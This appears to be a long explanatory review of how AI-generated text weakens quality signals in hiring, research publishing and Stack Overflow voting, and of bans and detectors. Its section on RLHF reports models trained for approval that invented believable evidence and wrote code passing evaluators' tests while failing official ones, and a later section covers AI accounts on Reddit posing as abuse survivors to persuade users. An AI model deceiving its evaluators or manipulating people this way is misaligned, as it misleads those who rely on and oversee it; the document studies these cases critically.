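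Even that small effort was informative. In the earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals, and the same worker did better when they spent longer. Those who spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers paid for tailoring but were not clearly willing to pay for the general qualities, perhaps because a worker can polish one proposal and send it to everybody.

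After language models spread, the pattern weakened or disappeared:

- Proposals written with the site's tool had an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period.
- A one-standard-deviation advantage was worth about $15 off the price instead of $26.
- Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.
- A high score no longer predicted a five-star result.

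The last finding rests on 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result almost as well as before, so careful workers were still better workers, but employers had lost a way to recognise them. The proposals' scores varied more than before, so an employer could still see that one proposal was better than another, but learned very little from the difference.

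Employers also had more applications to read, as the average number per job rose from 29 to 63. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers had relied on proposals because, with around 60 applications arriving within minutes, "it's really hard to figure out who is good and who is bad".

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if written proposals disappeared. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These changes were simulated, not observed, and the researchers inferred ability from workers' prices and effort, without a separate test of skill. The overall economic loss was modest, about 1%, partly because employers who hired weaker workers also paid less.

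Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Reputation helped predict five-star ratings, but it could not replace the information the proposals had provided.

Fortune (2026) describes a second study with similar results, in which Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye found that an AI writing assistant produced better-targeted cover letters and that employers then stopped relying on the letters. Their data also came from Freelancer.com, so the study is closer to a second look at the same market than to independent confirmation.

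Even when AI makes answers easy to write, they may still signal expertise in some settings. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can blur or sharpen the differences between people, depending on the conditions. For instance, if experts get much more out of the tool than beginners do, the gap between their answers could grow. That seems less likely where a beginner can paste in a question and copy out the reply.

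### Research papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same change in science. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the words in each abstract with those in older, human-written abstracts and in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They counted an author as a user of language models from the author's first paper whose abstract looked machine-assisted.

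After adopting the tools, researchers produced more papers than similar researchers who had not. The increases were 36%, 53% and 60% in three large preprint collections. They were largest among researchers with Asian names, many of whom were probably writing in a second language. Polished English may never have been a fair test of their research, so losing it as a signal has an advantage.

The researchers then compared the complexity of each paper's writing, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, with whether the paper was published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, which they used as a stand-in for quality. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning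 conference.

This result is stronger than the simple theory predicts. If everybody can produce complex prose without effort, readers should learn nothing about a paper's quality from it, but here it counted against the paper. Perhaps people with weaker results relied more on the tool. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked it down, in which case part of the effect reflects their dislike of the style rather than weaker work.

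The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it misses authors who edit the machine's text thoroughly. Researchers chose whether to use the tools. The productivity figures need particular caution, because an author can be classed as a user only in a month when they post a paper, and they may then be in the middle of a productive spell. Publication is also a proxy, since a paper can pass peer review and still be wrong.

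*More Versus Better* (2026) covers all 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* since 2021. Submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of AI-generated text, according to the Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*. They have also become much harder to read. Newport, in *Easy is Overrated*, reports that nearly 70% of the papers that relied heavily on AI never reach reviewers because editors reject them first.

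So the journal's filter still works, though it puts a considerable burden on the volunteers who run it. Its editors can reject a paper before readers see it, whereas Stack Overflow publishes answers first and leaves readers to find out whether they are any good.

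## Can voters tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct?

Readers are better than chance at telling correct answers from ones that only look correct, but in most experiments only slightly, even when they have time to check and know that some answers may be wrong.

### Testing ChatGPT in 2023

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Samia Kabir and three colleagues at Purdue University put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They chose roughly equal numbers of popular, average and obscure questions, and balanced the sample by question age and type.

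The researchers graded the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and with documentation and tutorials. This took 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer, more than twice the ten minutes of expert reading assumed in the earlier example. They counted an answer as correct only if it had no factual, conceptual, coding or terminology errors, and 52% of the answers failed. This standard is strict, because a working solution with one false remark would fail. They also rated 77% of the answers as verbose, meaning that they repeated themselves, strayed from the question or included unnecessary background.

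Few of the mistakes were visible at a glance. Only 2% of the coding errors were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and misused or invented functions for 39%. ChatGPT also did worse on questions where fewer people would notice a mistake, answering 55% of the popular questions correctly but only 42% of the obscure ones, which averaged 42 views each.

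The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All of them ran code from at least one answer, so they were probably more careful than most people who vote on the site.

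Participants still failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. However, ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer about 63% of the times they chose ChatGPT. With so few choices, the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. But there is no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers more often when those answers were right.

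When the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. One participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With 12 participants, they could have detected only a very strong link.

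Participants could tell which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so recognising a machine's style didn't protect them from its mistakes.

The study also offers some support for voting, because readers who saw a correct answer beside a wrong one could often pick the right one. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. But the sample was tiny, and the model is long out of date.

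### Why don't crowds average the errors away?

A group of readers can be right much more often than its individual members. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

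By the same arithmetic, if each voter has only a 40% chance of judging a particular answer correctly, a majority of the 101 will get it right about 2% of the time. A larger crowd is therefore more likely to misjudge a wrong answer that fools most voters.

This makes the average figure of 39% hard to interpret. It could mean that every wrong answer fools 39% of readers, and then a majority vote would reject nearly all of them. Or it could mean that 39% of wrong answers fool everybody and the rest fool nobody, and then extra voters wouldn't help at all. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but people tend to fall for the same things, so an answer whose tidy steps persuaded one reader will probably persuade the next.

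Votes also tell a site less when voters' mistakes are related. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* voters are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred voters are worth about nine, and no crowd of any size is worth more than ten.

Voters' mistakes can be related because the same text misled them, or because they saw how others had voted. Most sites show scores to people who haven't voted yet.

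### Following earlier votes

How much voters follow one another is hard to measure, because a post with many early votes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this by assigning the first vote at random. Over five months, they gave each of 101,281 comments on a social news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote.

The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it. This effect accumulated, producing the 25% rise in final ratings mentioned earlier. The extra vote was given regardless of a comment's quality, so quality can't explain the difference.

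Downvotes didn't have the opposite effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed a downvote with their own while others corrected it, and these reactions cancelled out. He also reports that the artificial votes attracted more voters, but at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

According to MIT News, the upvotes led others to upvote in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The IT result is the most relevant to Stack Overflow. The experiment didn't test why the topics differed. People may rely less on others when a subject has checkable answers, but economics and "fun", which also showed no herding effect, have little in common.

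Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, a large discussion site where users vote on posts and comments. They found a different pattern:

| What received the random vote | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the 2013 news site | +25% | no lasting effect |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
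| Reddit comments | no significant rise | −37% |

Differences in how the sites worked may explain some of the disagreement. Reddit ranks posts by score, so a vote also changes how many people see a post. Glenski and Weninger point out that the earlier experiment took place on a site that ordered comments only by time. Reddit's averages are also unstable because a few extremely popular posts dominate them. The experiments show that a single random vote can have lasting effects, but they don't support 25% as a general figure.

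Neither experiment measured whether a comment was true. Voters who follow a good early vote do no harm and may save themselves some work, but they add to the score without adding information. A later reader can't tell whether a score of 20 reflects twenty separate judgements or three judgements and seventeen votes that followed them.

### Position and length

On Stack Exchange, where an answer appears on the page seems to matter more than the number beside it.

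In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues analysed data from 250 Stack Exchange communities, including 23 million votes. They reconstructed each page as it looked just before someone voted or accepted an answer, then tested which of a dozen features best predicted the choice. The features included the answerer's reputation and the answer's age, readability and number of links.

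The most important factors in the voting were an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question. Both mattered more as the number of answers increased. Voters seem to have favoured the answer that took up the most room. They were not simply rewarding long and thorough answers, since an answer's total word count had a slightly negative effect.

Askers relied on an answer's position and length even more than voters did, which suggests that the acceptance mark is a poor guide to correctness. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although its text was the same. Even so, the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2.

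The study is observational, and Stack Exchange puts high-scoring answers first, so voters may have chosen the top answer because it was the best rather than because it came first. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) tried to separate these explanations by paying several hundred people to choose the most correct answer to each of ten real questions from a site for English learners. Some participants saw two or eight answers in random order. Others saw answers ranked by scores that the researchers had made up.

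When eight answers were listed in random order, participants still favoured those near the top. When the page showed invented scores, 68% of choices went to the top half of the list. Higher scores made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for position, but the highest score was always at the top, so the effects of score and position can't be fully separated. Oddly, with only two answers and no scores, people preferred the second.

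The researchers also found a natural experiment on Stack Overflow. Until August 2009, the site broke ties in score by listing the older answer first. After that, it ordered tied answers at random. Older answers were up to 30% more likely to receive a vote under the old rule. With 15 answers on the page, for example, the older answer's chance of being chosen was about 45% when it came first and 35% under random ordering. Random ordering still put it first half the time, so the researchers estimated that its chance when it came second was about 25%. Because the two answers were tied, their scores can't explain the difference.

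The most worrying result was that, on pages with two answers, the top one received almost the same share of votes on real non-technical Stack Exchange sites as in the experiment, where its position was arbitrary. If voters were mainly responding to quality, the top answer should have done better on the real sites, where it had earned its position. On pages with eight answers it did do better, so quality had some effect.

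Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reached a similar conclusion using instrumental variables. This statistical method relies on a variable that affects votes only through the factor being studied, such as an answer's position. They estimated that simpler methods overstate the effect of early votes by a factor of about two and understate the effect of being listed first by a factor of up to 1.9. The method depends on assumptions that data can't fully verify.

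They also found that simpler methods understate the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and that badges influence voters more than reputation scores do. So a badge that someone won by posting a lot may earn their next answer more votes, whatever its quality. *The Myopia of Crowds* found little effect from reputation, but badges weren't among its main features, so the two results are compatible.

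These results explain how the wrong Python answer from the earlier example could stay on top for years. Its early votes put it at the top of the page, where it attracted more votes, and the asker's tick brought in others. Even if the vote count influenced no one, early votes would still matter because they determine the order of the answers.

### Training a model to win approval

A person who wants votes has to guess what readers like, but a company can train a language model directly on readers' reactions, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and the company trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this could make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

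*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide within three minutes which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

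The evaluators judged output on 250 questions per task from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. Approval rose substantially in every case, while correctness barely changed.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
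| Reading | Predicted votes on a public AI leaderboard | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin flip, even though they made an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

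The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the evaluator's tests made the worse program look better. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

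This also shows that testing an answer may not reveal its errors. Evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, and training had rewarded the programs for passing tests of that kind. The asker in the Python example made the same mistake by trying the code only on 1, 2, 2, 3.

Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment even closer to Stack Overflow. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to maximize predicted upvotes on Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse.

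### Was the experiment fair?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that faults in the set-up produced much of the effect. They examined the code and found that the reading model was usually given only the beginning of the passage. They estimate that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model that supplied the rewards never received the passage, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

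The researchers repeated the training for one of the three cases, the reading task with leaderboard votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the rewards rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

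The critique appeared in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, and the original researchers replied there. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long document either, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The critics have the stronger argument about RLHF in general. A company would normally give its model the material it needs to answer a question, and the original paper didn't mention these restrictions. Its numbers therefore aren't reliable estimates of how much ordinary training misleads people.

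The flawed version is more interesting for voting systems, though, because many voters, like that reward model, see an answer and an argument but don't check either against anything. Someone who posts generated answers without understanding them is in much the same position as the model that couldn't see the passage. Together, the original experiment and the critique suggest that rewarding approval improves accuracy when the author can find the right answer and the judge can check it, and encourages persuasion when neither can. This interpretation is based on one repeated case, with small models and no new human judgements.

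### What has changed since 2023?

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so the 52% error rate no longer applies to them. Readers have changed less, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating models' answers still relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

Readers also like generated text in areas where there is little to check. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for advice from a Reddit community about self-discipline. People experienced in giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared the replies without knowing their source and ranked answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the replies that Reddit's voters had scored highest. The rankings measure approval, and the advice may well have been good, but they suggest that a generated answer could now compete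 with the best human ones for votes. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure, so a model that does better on standard tests doesn't necessarily win more approval.

Warnings inside an answer may not help readers much. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a language model's response to it. The responses contradicted the statement openly, contradicted it only indirectly, agreed with it before raising an indirect objection, or simply agreed. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably communicate that the statement was inaccurate.

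Readers would be misled less often if models declined to answer when they didn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 30 and declines the rest, so about 20% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only three and declines the rest, so about 4% of its answers are wrong. Someone posting the first model's answers would leave readers with far more errors to find, even though both models know the same amount.

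### Are rarer errors harder to catch?

Voters can probably tell the difference, but the experiments described here can't settle the question because their readers had plenty of errors to find. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions in the Purdue study, and the models in Wen and colleagues' study were wrong about half the time or more. Psychologists have found that people searching images, as baggage screeners do, miss more targets when targets are rare. Reading answers is a different task, but readers could also miss more errors when errors are rare.

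Even if readers stayed equally alert, their votes would mean something different. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The illustrative figures below cover 1,000 answers.

| | Half of answers wrong | One in twenty wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 200 | 20 |
| Correct answers approved | 450 | 855 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 31% | 2.3% |
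| Wrong answers rejected | 300 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 14% | 76% |

Approved answers are much more likely to be correct in the second column, mainly because most answers there were correct before anyone voted. The share of wrong answers falls from 5% of all answers to 2.3% of approved ones. If readers became less alert and approved 80% of the wrong answers, it would fall only to 4.5%.

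Rejections become much less informative as wrong answers become rarer. Most rejected answers are wrong when half of all answers are wrong, but when only one in twenty is wrong, three out of four rejected answers are correct, even though readers are just as good at judging. An author who received a downvote would then often be right to ignore it, whether they had tested the answer carefully or had used a good model and tested nothing.

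## Did generated answers win points, and did banning them help?

Stack Overflow doesn't label generated answers, so nobody knows how many points they have earned. Indirect signs in the site's data suggest that askers may have become slightly less willing to accept answers from people who were probably using ChatGPT. The clearest case of generated text winning readers' approval comes from Reddit, where people were judging arguments rather than code.

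### Askers who started answering

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.48 million Stack Overflow answers from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They classified users by their posts in the first year. Someone with at least ten posts was a habitual asker if 80% or more of them were questions, and a habitual answerer if 80% or more were answers. About 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times, while 1.2% were habitual askers and 2.2% were habitual answerers.

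The researchers used a method called an interrupted time series. It fits a straight line to weekly figures from before an event, extends the line past the event, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. For one group of users, the model is

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*P* + *β*₃*s*

where *Y* is the weekly figure, *t* is the number of weeks since the data began, *P* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and *s* is the number of weeks since the release. *β*₁ is the old trend, *β*₂ is the sudden jump when ChatGPT came out, and *β*₃ is the change in the trend from then on.

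Answers per user jumped by 0.175 among habitual askers, from a starting level of 1.10. Among habitual answerers, they dropped by about 0.22, from a starting level of 3.76, and kept falling.

Most of the habitual askers who had also posted answers stopped doing so after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, 7,308 habitual askers had posted at least one answer, but only 3,413 did so afterwards. The average number of answers per person, among those who answered, rose partly because the people who stopped had posted fewer each. Multiplying the averages by the number of people gives about 16,000 answers before and 9,100 after, a fall of more than 40%. Only 611 habitual askers began answering for the first time after the release.

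Sorting users creates another problem. By chance, questions will have made up an unusually large share of some people's posts in the first year, and in the second year these people would tend to drift back towards their normal mix of questions and answers. Habitual answerers would drift the other way. Because the first year ended on the day ChatGPT came out, this drift would look like a sudden change on that day even if ChatGPT had no effect.

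### Were their answers generated?

To find out whether people were posting ChatGPT's text, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 randomly chosen questions from the site and compared its answers with the ones users had posted. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating two lists as vectors **a** and **b**, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

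When ChatGPT was released, the average similarity of habitual askers' answers to ChatGPT's rose by 0.018, from about 0.56. The average for habitual answerers hardly changed, but it started higher, at about 0.62, and stayed higher. An expert's answer can resemble ChatGPT's because both are correct. For example, one of the five closest matches in the study explains that the "NC" in the name of a Windows message stands for "non-client", which can be written in only a few ways.

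The rise in similarity is therefore better evidence than the level, and it is small, at 0.018. If pasted answers have a similarity of about 0.9, like the closest matches, that rise would suggest that about one answer in twenty was pasted. The true share could be higher, since people may have edited the generated text or used a different version of ChatGPT.

### Did askers reject them?

Kim and colleagues measured success by the share of answers that askers accepted. They couldn't use votes because the public data include only each post's running total, not its history. The results for all four groups are below.

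| Group | Share accepted at the start | Jump at ChatGPT's release (percentage points) | Change in similarity to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual askers | 34.3% | −2.0 | +0.018 |
| Habitual answerers | 40.1% | +2.3 | −0.001 |
| Users who did both | 29.4% | −1.5 | +0.019 |
| Occasional users | 17.4% | +5.3 | +0.017 |

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between habitual askers and habitual answerers. The askers' new answers may have contained more mistakes, which the people receiving them noticed. Or people may have become warier in general and preferred answers from established names. The researchers ruled out two other causes. Habitual askers had not moved to harder or more neglected questions in a way that would explain the fall, and they faced fewer competing answers.

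The occasional users don't fit either explanation. Their answers moved towards ChatGPT's by almost the same amount as the habitual askers', so mistakes in generated text should have hurt them too. They also had the least established names on the site, yet their acceptance rate rose the most.

Part of that rise may come from the sample, which included only people who had posted before ChatGPT's release. Before the release, the occasional group included many first-time visitors, but afterwards it included only people who had come back, and they probably wrote better answers.

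The first explanation also works only if askers were very good judges. If one answer in twenty was generated and askers rejected every one, the acceptance rate would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, close to the 2.0 the researchers found. But the programmers in the Purdue experiment, who were checking carefully, preferred ChatGPT's answer about a third of the time. Either there were more generated answers than the rough estimate, or something else also lowered the acceptance rate.

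One possibility is that habitual askers changed how often they answered their own questions. Stack Overflow lets people accept their own answers, and the study's measure counts every accepted answer. Another is the ban, which Stack Overflow introduced five days after ChatGPT's release. Weekly data can't separate the effects of the two, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Moderators were also deleting the generated answers they recognised, and deleted posts don't appear in the public data, so the study could include only the generated answers that moderators missed.

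So there is some evidence that generated answers did worse with askers, but it is weak, and none of it concerns votes.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view has shifted can publicly credit the commenter who changed it with a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments in these debates.

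The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. This shows that generated comments could repeatedly win the community's highest mark of approval from people who didn't know an AI had written them. Without a matching figure for people replying to the same posts, we can't tell whether the AI was more persuasive than they were.

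They won some of that approval under false pretences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Personal experience is persuasive in an argument, but readers can't check a stranger's, whereas someone who asks a question on Stack Overflow can at least run the code in the answer.

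A delta is also meant to record that someone changed their mind, not whether the argument was true, and the person who gives it is the best judge of whether their mind changed. An acceptance mark on Stack Overflow is supposed to have some connection with whether the answer works, so the results from Reddit may not carry over.

Readers didn't expose the experiment. Reddit's automatic spam filters restricted 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's copy of the 404 Media article. The community's moderators found out only after the experiment was over, and told members in a long public message. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces part of that message.

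The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". It broke the community's rules against undisclosed AI and automated accounts, and nobody had consented to take part. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, described it as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the researchers replied that they had ethics approval, were studying a real threat from persuasive AI, and believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they had also read each comment before posting it, to keep out harmful content, but he calls the comments "grade A slop".

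The researchers' argument has some merit, since someone with worse motives could do the same thing and tell nobody. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness without deceiving anyone, by using an offline archive of the same community. An archive can't show whether a real person would have given a delta, though, so that method measures something slightly different.

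The University of Zurich told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The counts of comments and deltas are therefore about all the evidence available from the experiment, and they haven't been peer reviewed.

### What happened on sites with a ban

By April 2023, 18 of the roughly 180 Stack Exchange sites had banned generated content. The bans came at different times, and *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare sites that had a ban with sites that didn't.

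The researchers used difference-in-differences. If questions rise by 5% on sites with a ban and fall by 8% on similar sites without one over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the ban is the difference, about 13 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the sites equally, such as ChatGPT's growing popularity. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the bans. To make that more likely, the researchers matched sites on their age, subject, number of questions and several other features, which left 15 sites with bans and 85 without.

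After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, and the number of answers per question didn't change significantly. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 16%, a relative drop of roughly a fifth.

These changes all came from sites on subjects such as culture, the arts and professional life, where questions rose by nearly a quarter and quick acceptances fell by 6.7 points. On science and technology sites, neither changed significantly.

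Stack Overflow can't have been among the sites in these comparisons. The busiest site in the matched sample received about 525 new questions in its busiest week, while Stack Overflow was receiving around 25,000 a week. A typical site in the sample received about 15, so a rise of 13% means about two more questions a week. Ma, He and colleagues cite a working paper by Wang and Zheng (2024), which mainly examined Stack Overflow and found that both questions and answers fell after the ban.

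The average effects across all sites are also less certain than the effects on non-technical sites. Standard difference-in-differences can give wrong estimates when sites adopt a ban at different times, because it compares some sites with others that already have one. When the researchers used a method that avoids this, they found no significant effect across all sites combined. On the non-technical sites, questions still rose, and the fall in quick acceptances grew to 11.4 points.

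### Did the bans make answers more accurate?

Under the ban, about 33 fewer questions in every 1,000 had an accepted answer within eight hours. Ma, He and colleagues didn't measure whether answers were correct, and an accepted answer can be wrong, so this fall could be good or bad. The ban made people wait for no reason if ChatGPT would have answered those 33 questions correctly, but it kept them from accepting convincing nonsense if ChatGPT would have answered wrongly.

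As an indirect check, the researchers gave ChatGPT up to ten old questions from each site, 1,612 in all. Two people with graduate-level education compared its answers with the accepted human ones and rated the reliability of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 5, giving an average of about 3.4. Quick acceptances fell only on the sites where ChatGPT scored well, by 5.1 points, which suggests that many of the missing answers would have been useful. The number of questions rose only on the sites where it scored badly, perhaps because people there were more willing to ask once they could expect a reply from a person.

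The ratings are a rough guide, since two raters can't be experts in everything from religion to woodworking. The raters also treated the accepted answer as correct, but acceptance is one of the scores that may be unreliable.

After a non-technical site introduced a ban, people also asked longer and more subjective questions, and a larger share of the askers were experienced users. Such questions take longer to answer well, so quick acceptances might have fallen even if nobody on the site had used ChatGPT to write answers.

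For programmers, the most relevant result is that the study found no significant effect on technical sites. The researchers suggest that people answering technical questions already had to do the work themselves, because ChatGPT was bad at those questions in early 2023. Models are now much better at them, so a ban today might slow down technical sites as well, and it would keep out fewer errors.

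Some communities have reasons to ban generated text that don't depend on its accuracy. Hacker News, for instance, asks people not to post generated comments because it wants conversation between humans. Such a rule is no easier to enforce than one meant to keep out wrong answers.

### How reliable are detectors?

A ban on generated answers requires someone to decide which answers are generated. Ma, He and colleagues ran a detector on 230,000 answers, and it rated 3.6% of them at least 90% likely to be generated. That share fell sharply on sites after they introduced a ban and rose slightly on other sites, so the bans seem to have reduced the use of generated answers.

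The 3.6% figure is harder to trust than the fall. If the detector wrongly flagged just 2% of human-written answers, more than half of the answers it flagged would be human-written.

When only a small minority of answers are generated, even a detector that is 95% accurate can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 36 out of 1,000 answers are generated, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the human answers. It would flag about 34 generated answers and 48 human ones, so a moderator who deleted everything it flagged would be wrong more often than right. If the detector flagged only 1% of the human answers, the number wrongly flagged would fall to about ten.

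SOGPTSpotter, the detector that Suyu Ma and colleagues built for Stack Overflow, tries to do better by using the question. It first has ChatGPT write its own answer, called the reference, and then measures how closely the suspect answer resembles it. The researchers trained it on 6,000 questions, each with a human answer, a reference and a second ChatGPT answer that they had tried to make sound human. Training pushes the distance from the reference to the generated answer, *d*(*r*, *g*), below the distance to the human one, *d*(*r*, *h*). The usual way to do this is to minimise

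max(0, *d*(*r*, *g*) − *d*(*r*, *h*) + *m*)

where *m* is a safety margin. Once the human answer is further away than the generated one by at least *m*, there is nothing left to correct.

The detector did better than several general-purpose ones, including GPTZero, and Stack Overflow's moderators removed 47 posts that it had flagged. The removals show that moderators found the flags believable, but they don't prove that ChatGPT wrote the posts, because the moderators had no confirmation from the people who posted them either.

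The human answers in the training data were all accepted ones with more than five upvotes, by users with more than 1,000 points. That is a sensible way to collect good writing, but it leaves out beginners, people with awkward English and anyone who writes unusually formally. Moderators are most likely to need a detector for new accounts, whose writing is least represented in the training data. Comparing answers with a reference could also penalise someone for being right, as in the "non-client" example.

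### The moderators' strike

Doubts about detection led to open conflict in 2023. At the end of May, the company behind Stack Exchange told its volunteer moderators that, in nearly all cases, they should stop deleting answers and suspending users solely because they suspected AI use. Many moderators went on strike on 5 June. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, attribute the strike to ambiguity in the company's AI policies. They also mention users' complaints that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers.

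The company argued that detectors were unreliable and that false accusations were driving away honest contributors. The moderators replied that, besides using detectors, they looked at how a person wrote, how quickly they posted and whether their style had suddenly changed. They objected that the company had imposed the policy without consulting them and that its private instructions went further than the published version. Above all, they feared that wrong answers would pile up if they could no longer remove them.

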